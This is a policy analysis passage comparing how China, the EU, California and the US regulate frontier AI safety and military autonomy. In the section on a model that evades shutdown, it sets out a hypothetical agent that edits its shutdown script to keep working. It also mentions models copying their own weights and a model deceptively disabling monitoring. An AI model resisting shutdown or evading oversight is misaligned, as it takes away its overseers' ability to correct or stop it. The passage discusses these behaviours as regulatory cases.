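The argument for consistency is much stronger against Amodei's proposal than it would be against a conditional pause that applied equally to both countries. Such a pause could, for example, require a developer to stop training a model that has escaped from its test environment until engineers understand why. American models have escaped too, so China could not easily object that this rule preserved an American lead, though it could still object that neither side could verify compliance.

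Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November, suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They might, for instance, require proof that an agent stops on command. That would slow only companies that could not provide the proof, and it would give the governments something more definite to negotiate than the general pace of AI.

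## Comparison with Western policy

Western governments, companies and researchers disagree about what makes AI dangerous and who should deal with it, so a Chinese policy can resemble one Western position and contradict another. The EU, like China, gives a regulator power over developers, but its AI law also limits how police and other public authorities may use AI. The US government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers, while California imposes legal duties on them.

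### Where Western actors see the danger

| Actor | Main dangers | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights; "systemic" risks from the most capable models | Developers and users of AI, including public authorities; the European Commission enforces the rules for large models |
| US government | Hackers and rival states using AI; dependence on a single supplier | Companies, mostly by agreement; military and intelligence agencies for their own systems |
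| California | Catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | The largest developers, who must publish safety plans and report incidents |
| UK | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, crime and loss of control | A government institute that tests models with developers' cooperation |
| AI companies | Dangerous abilities in their own and their rivals' models | The companies themselves; some also want government rules |
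| Safety researchers | Losing control of systems more capable than people | Companies and governments, if necessary by slowing development |

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI. Governments and companies may not rate people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances. China's State Council, by contrast, promoted biometric identification for the police in its 2017 plan. European lawmakers regarded the state as a possible source of harm, whereas Chinese regulators mostly regard it as the protector, although the 2021 ethical norms include an article against officials misusing their power. The AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it limits European armies no more than the CAC's rules limit the PLA.

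The Trump administration at first focused on removing obstacles to AI development. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change of approach. The immediate cause was a security problem. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that fear of Anthropic's Mythos model, known for its hacking ability, also led officials to open a dialogue with China.

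In August leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), the administration does not plan to publish it, so outsiders cannot see which models it covers or what thresholds it uses. This reverses the usual contrast in openness between the two countries, since TC260 publishes the pass marks for Chinese chatbots.

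British and American officials have also shifted from talking about safety towards talking about security. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In Chinese, *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese agency could make the same change without renaming itself.

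The two Western institutes are government bodies that test models. China's own institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that China chose this structure so that the government did not have to choose among competing organizations. The coalition gives several of them a voice, but foreign governments have no single obvious Chinese counterpart for technical work.

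Western researchers often worry most about loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) recounts how three of them travelled to China in the spring of 2026 to explain this concern. They called it "the American case", but they went as private experts, and the US government had not adopted their priorities. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, similarly warned before the September summit that models could soon exceed people's ability to understand and control them. It wanted the two governments to help create more time to prepare.

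### A model that evades shutdown

A developer has trained a large model to work as an agent. Testers give it a long programming task and tell it that the computer will shut down before the task is finished. In 4 of 100 trials, the model edits the shutdown script and keeps working. The developer already uses the model internally to write code and wants to release it to the public in three months.

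If the company is in Shanghai, the CAC's generative AI measures do not require it to report the result, because they do not cover models that the public cannot use. Before release, the company must pass a security assessment and file the model. But the tests mostly measure the model's answers, and a model that edits shutdown scripts may still decline every banned question. Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework describes such tampering, but the Framework is only guidance. The company could therefore complete its filing without fixing the problem, unless an official asked about it.

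After release, the measures require the company to stop and report illegal content, which does not include an edited script. If the agent goes on to damage a network, incident-reporting rules in force since November 2025 require an ordinary network operator to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours. That deadline is shorter than the EU's or California's, but the duty depends on the damage, not on the model's refusal to stop.

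The EU would treat the finding as evidence about a risk that the developer must manage. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The Act also requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply.

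The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Before testing, the company must define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. If a shutdown test shows a risk above the acceptable level, the company should add safeguards or hold the model back. The company usually also needs an outside evaluator, and it must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by about the time of release.

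But the company does not need the AI Office's approval. It sets the acceptable level and judges its own result, so a developer under pressure could decide that 4 failures in 100 trials are tolerable because the model only edited a script in a test. The Commission's powers apply mainly after that decision. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model, demand further safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that discovers a model has copied its own weights out of the company's systems must report this within five days.

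California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not set a maximum rate of shutdown failures, and developers do not need state permission to release a model.

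SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out is exempt, so the 4 failed trials would probably not count as an incident. If the model deceptively disabled the monitoring of its ordinary coding work, the company might have to tell the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

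| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for shutdown before release | None required; TC260 guidance covers the behaviour | Assessment of loss of control, for developers that follow the code | Risk assessment under the company's own framework |
| Who learns of the result | Nobody outside the company has to | The AI Office, in the model report | The public, in a summary that may omit details |
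| Power to stop a release | The CAC can withhold a filing number | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict or recall the model | None |
| Report after an accident | Within hours for serious network incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Model used only inside the company | Outside the generative AI measures | Mostly outside the Act if the company never sells it or builds services on it | Covered; regular risk summaries go to the emergency services office |

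Of the three jurisdictions, China has the strongest powers to stop a public release, but its regulators do not require the test that would give them a reason to use those powers. EU rules address the relevant danger but leave the first decision to the developer. Only California's rules clearly cover the months before release, when a developer is using the model internally. The penalty there, up to $1 million per violation, is small for companies of the size the rules cover.

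What the US federal government learns about the model would depend on the company's agreement with CAISI and on the unpublished framework. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the administration was considering a mandatory review before release, but the framework that companies accepted in August was voluntary. Britain's institute could also test the model, but only if the developer gave it access or published the weights.

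China and the United States each have strengths that match some of the other's gaps. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, observes that research on the safety of frontier models is long established in the United States and newer in China, while China has four years' experience of mandatory registration and testing. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from China's administrative procedures, but does not want them to copy the Chinese system, much of which conflicts with free speech. Chinese regulators could add a shutdown test to their existing filing process, whereas Californian lawmakers would first have to create such a process.

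The EU's AI Act may apply to some Chinese developers, because it covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its exemptions for open-source models do not extend to those with systemic risk. A Chinese developer that offers a large open-weight model in the EU could therefore have to assess the risk of loss of control, which no binding rule requires in China.

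### Human judgment over weapons

The American counterpart to China's papers on autonomous weapons is an internal order, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It governs how the armed forces design, test, approve and use such weapons. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no replacement appears to be public, so the January 2023 text remains the latest available version.

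The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons still requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, but the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized officials for repeating the 2012 wording instead of clarifying it. The flexibility is deliberate, since a sailor operating a gun that shoots down missiles cannot exercise the same judgment as a pilot dropping a single bomb. The vague wording also allows the military to relax the standard without changing the text.

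The directive regulates how autonomous weapons are developed and fielded. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023). Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

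Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals, including human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at incoming missiles or other objects. The directive does not apply to mines or to autonomous software for cyberattacks. The cyberattack exclusion has become more important since 2023 because AI agents can now find and exploit software flaws by themselves.

Under the American directive, the hypothetical swarm of fifty tank-hunting drones would need both rounds of approval because it chooses its own targets and attacks instead of defending a base. Officials would ask whether it can tell tanks from tractors in the valley, whether it stays there, and what it does when the enemy jams the radio. They could approve a swarm that nobody can recall during jamming if the drones end the attack by themselves when they reach the commander's limits. Under China's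 2022 paper, the same swarm would no longer be acceptable once people could not suspend it, though the proposed ban would not cover it.

China's wording is stricter about interrupting a weapon, but the American rules are far more specific about how to test it and who may approve it. Just Security roughly equates the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, and its operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. The Pentagon's directive also permits fully autonomous weapons after review. Chinese diplomats can object that this falls short of keeping every weapon "under human control", but their American counterparts can ask which Chinese officer must approve such a weapon before it enters service.

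No published PLA order, regulation or manual is known to serve the same purpose as Directive 3000.09. The nearest official texts are the 2025 white paper, which states a principle, and the PLA Daily articles that Lim counted, which defend the commander's authority but set out no procedure. The PLA may have a secret order of this kind. Its researchers have discussed testing standards, and a modern army can hardly buy autonomous weapons without some process for approving them. But neither foreign governments nor Chinese citizens could read such an order, so China's promise of human control is harder to check than the American promise of human judgment.

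The published directive shows outsiders what the Pentagon requires, but not how strictly officials apply it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent, and the directive is easier to change than a law.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put a fuller version into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the software selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would create a database of failures and near misses.

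The Senate draft would bring American rules closer to China's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon, and would also require the records an investigator would need. Senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The administration had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that tests weapons, which would undermine any requirement to test them in realistic conditions. The corresponding House bill was shorter and left more to the Pentagon.

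In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy to encourage similar practices abroad. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. The endorsing governments agreed to review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and contains no bans.

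| | China's 2022 UN paper | US Directive 3000.09 | 2023 political declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Proposed for all countries | The US Defense Department | Endorsing countries, as a political commitment |
| Human role | Acceptable weapons are always under human control | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment | Appropriate care, within a responsible human chain of command |
| Stopping a weapon | People can suspend it at any time | Operators can deactivate functions; the weapon stops or asks if it cannot keep within limits | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
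| Approval | Each country decides | Senior officials, before development and before fielding | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses |
| Weapons banned | Those with all five listed features | None | None |

In the first version of the declaration, the United States also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It removed that sentence before other countries began to endorse the text in November 2023. A year later, Xi accepted the same principle in his statement with Biden. The lack of a Chinese endorsement is therefore weak evidence that China rejected everything in the declaration. The declaration was also an American project outside the UN, and China objects to such arrangements.

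Some allied governments do not use the American phrase. The UK asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" and regards weapons that attack without it as unacceptable. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, lists three official formulations among Australia's coalition partners. All of them let commanders decide what the circumstances require. China criticized the same discretion in 2016 when it called "meaningful human control" too vague.

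### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

In January 2026 the American debate about control shifted from weapons to the companies that supply the AI, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in March by designating the company a supply chain risk, which Liang counts among "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

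Tom's Hardware reported in May that a federal judge had called the designation "Orwellian". Hegseth and Trump had outlined a six-month phase-out of the government's use of Anthropic's tools, and two lawsuits were unresolved. While one part of the government was punishing Anthropic for limits on its products, the company had renegotiated its agreement to let another part, CAISI, test how dangerous its models were.

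Hegseth's case has some merit, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and a company does not. If a supplier could switch off a targeting system during a war because it disapproved of an operation, soldiers might die. Anthropic argued that current models should not control weapons without human involvement or be used against the domestic population, and that existing law does not fully rule out these uses. Requiring use to be "lawful" does little to limit autonomous weapons in the United States, because the main rule on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

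On 5 June, Trump broadened the Pentagon's position in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum orders military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as a way to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

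The Trump administration's memorandum defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct the system when needed. Chinese leaders have never published a definition of the term. The memorandum separates controllability from reliability, robustness and "steerability", which means shaping a system's internal behaviour towards chosen goals. Engineers could test a system for each of these properties.

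Trump also asked for a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". This is close to *zizhu kekong*, except that the supplier who might cut off the Pentagon is American. The dispute with Anthropic is about whose control matters. A model that refuses to guide an autonomous weapon is less controllable for the officer who gives the order, but its developer would call the refusal a safety feature. China's demand for controllable military AI doesn't specify whose control it means either, but the Party's claim to absolute leadership over the armed forces clearly implies that it means the Party's.

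Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, criticized the American demand. According to The Truth International, he said that "allowing algorithms to determine life and death could erode accountability in war" and warned of a future like that in the film *The Terminator*. He called for "human primacy" and for all AI weapons to remain under human control, and offered to work with other countries through the UN.

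Jiang's criticism of the Pentagon is partly justified. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted access to AI models would remove one outside check on autonomous weapons, and it came while officials were also reconsidering their internal rules. But Jiang did not identify a comparable check on the PLA. No Chinese company is publicly known to have refused the PLA a military use of its AI, and Chinese law requires organizations to cooperate with state intelligence work. The PLA, which also wants AI for targeting, has asked for DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public. Anyone can run these models without the developer's permission, so the PLA does not need to demand unrestricted access.

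American critics objected to the expansion of state power on different grounds. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a privacy organization in Washington, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Trump did instruct agencies in the memorandum not to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. He also told them not to "embed ideological bias", which requires an official to decide what counts as bias. This instruction is much narrower than China's requirement that public chatbots respect core socialist values, because it concerns the government's own systems. However, both governments now take positions on the political content of a model's answers.

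### Channing Lee's contrast between safety and control

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Americans weigh safety against speed, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. Americans ask what a model might do, whether it could escape human oversight and how much evidence a developer needs before releasing it. The Party wants AI to spread quickly through the economy but fears that it will weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order.

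In China's tension between control and speed, Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control. The planning agency and the industry ministry are on the side of speed, and must help raise the use of agents and smart devices above 90 percent by 2030. A smaller group concerned with frontier risks includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and parts of the science ministry, but it has much less authority. The difference also affects companies, because a politically sensitive answer can endanger a Chinese developer's business immediately, while dealing with the risk of a future catastrophe is easier to postpone.

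The binding rules support Lee's view. A Chinese regulator is more likely to block the model in the shutdown example for an answer about Taiwan than for editing a script. The exemption for internal use also supports Lee's view. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible, and officials who trust their power to do so have less reason to fear AI.

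Lee's evidence is weaker. Lee calls the September essay by Chen Yixin the clearest evidence, but an essay by the state security minister is a poor guide to the views of the whole leadership. NSPM-11 shows a president concerned with speed, suppliers, the chain of command and controllable systems, and an outsider who read nothing else might conclude that Americans weigh control against speed too. Lee also compares an argument among American companies, researchers and politicians with the priorities of the Chinese state. The contrast between the two governments is smaller. Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy", and wrote before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

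A public debate about safety and speed also requires people to be free to take part. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the quiet of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent", in the words of its introductory text. If Wang is right, the shortage of Chinese calls for a slowdown is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think. There are, however, signs of real differences in outlook between Chinese and American researchers. The host of *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked a Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they did not, and wondered whether Americans really did.

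Chinese readers follow Western arguments about advanced AI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, draws on more than 60 articles and posts from mainland media about four Western essays on the subject. Many presented the essays' warnings as urgent and credible, though they often left out competition with the United States and the Party's control. This is evidence of interest among people who write for the Chinese public, but it does not show how many officials share that interest.

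The official texts on loss of control are a more serious problem for Lee's contrast. Lee acknowledges that the risk is "not absent" from Chinese policy, but how much attention it receives also matters. TC260 lists models' refusal to shut down among the flaws already observed, and the EU's code and California's law address the same danger. The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry jointly wrote the May 2026 guidelines on agents, so the institutions that Lee associates with control and those Lee associates with speed agreed on text about what an agent may do without its user's permission. The Party's control of information does not explain this text, which concerns how machines behave.

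The strongest recent example appeared after Lee wrote, on 16 November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce systems whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers think the passage reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Even so, an editor at the centre of the Party's system allowed publication of the claim that safety researchers in California most want governments to accept.

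Soon after the Third Plenum of July 2024, an analyst told the China Media Project that the leadership had moved away from treating AI mainly as a public opinion problem it could leave to the CAC, and now saw it as an issue of national power and geopolitical position. If so, speed, political control and technical safety have competed for attention in Beijing for some time. They also compete in Washington, where the administration wants faster military adoption, resists limits set by suppliers and has started to test the most capable models.

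Lee's description ranks what Chinese officials can enforce more accurately than it describes what they worry about. They have years of experience blocking political content but almost none testing whether an AI agent will stop when told to. Western governments have more access to the people who study AI failures, although they have less experience licensing AI products. Both sides largely leave their armed forces out of the civilian debate. Lee finds little evidence in published PLA doctrine of a group that favors restraint, although individual officers have warned of weapons that escape control or start unintended conflicts. US senators wrote similar warnings into a draft bill that also endorsed more autonomous weapons.
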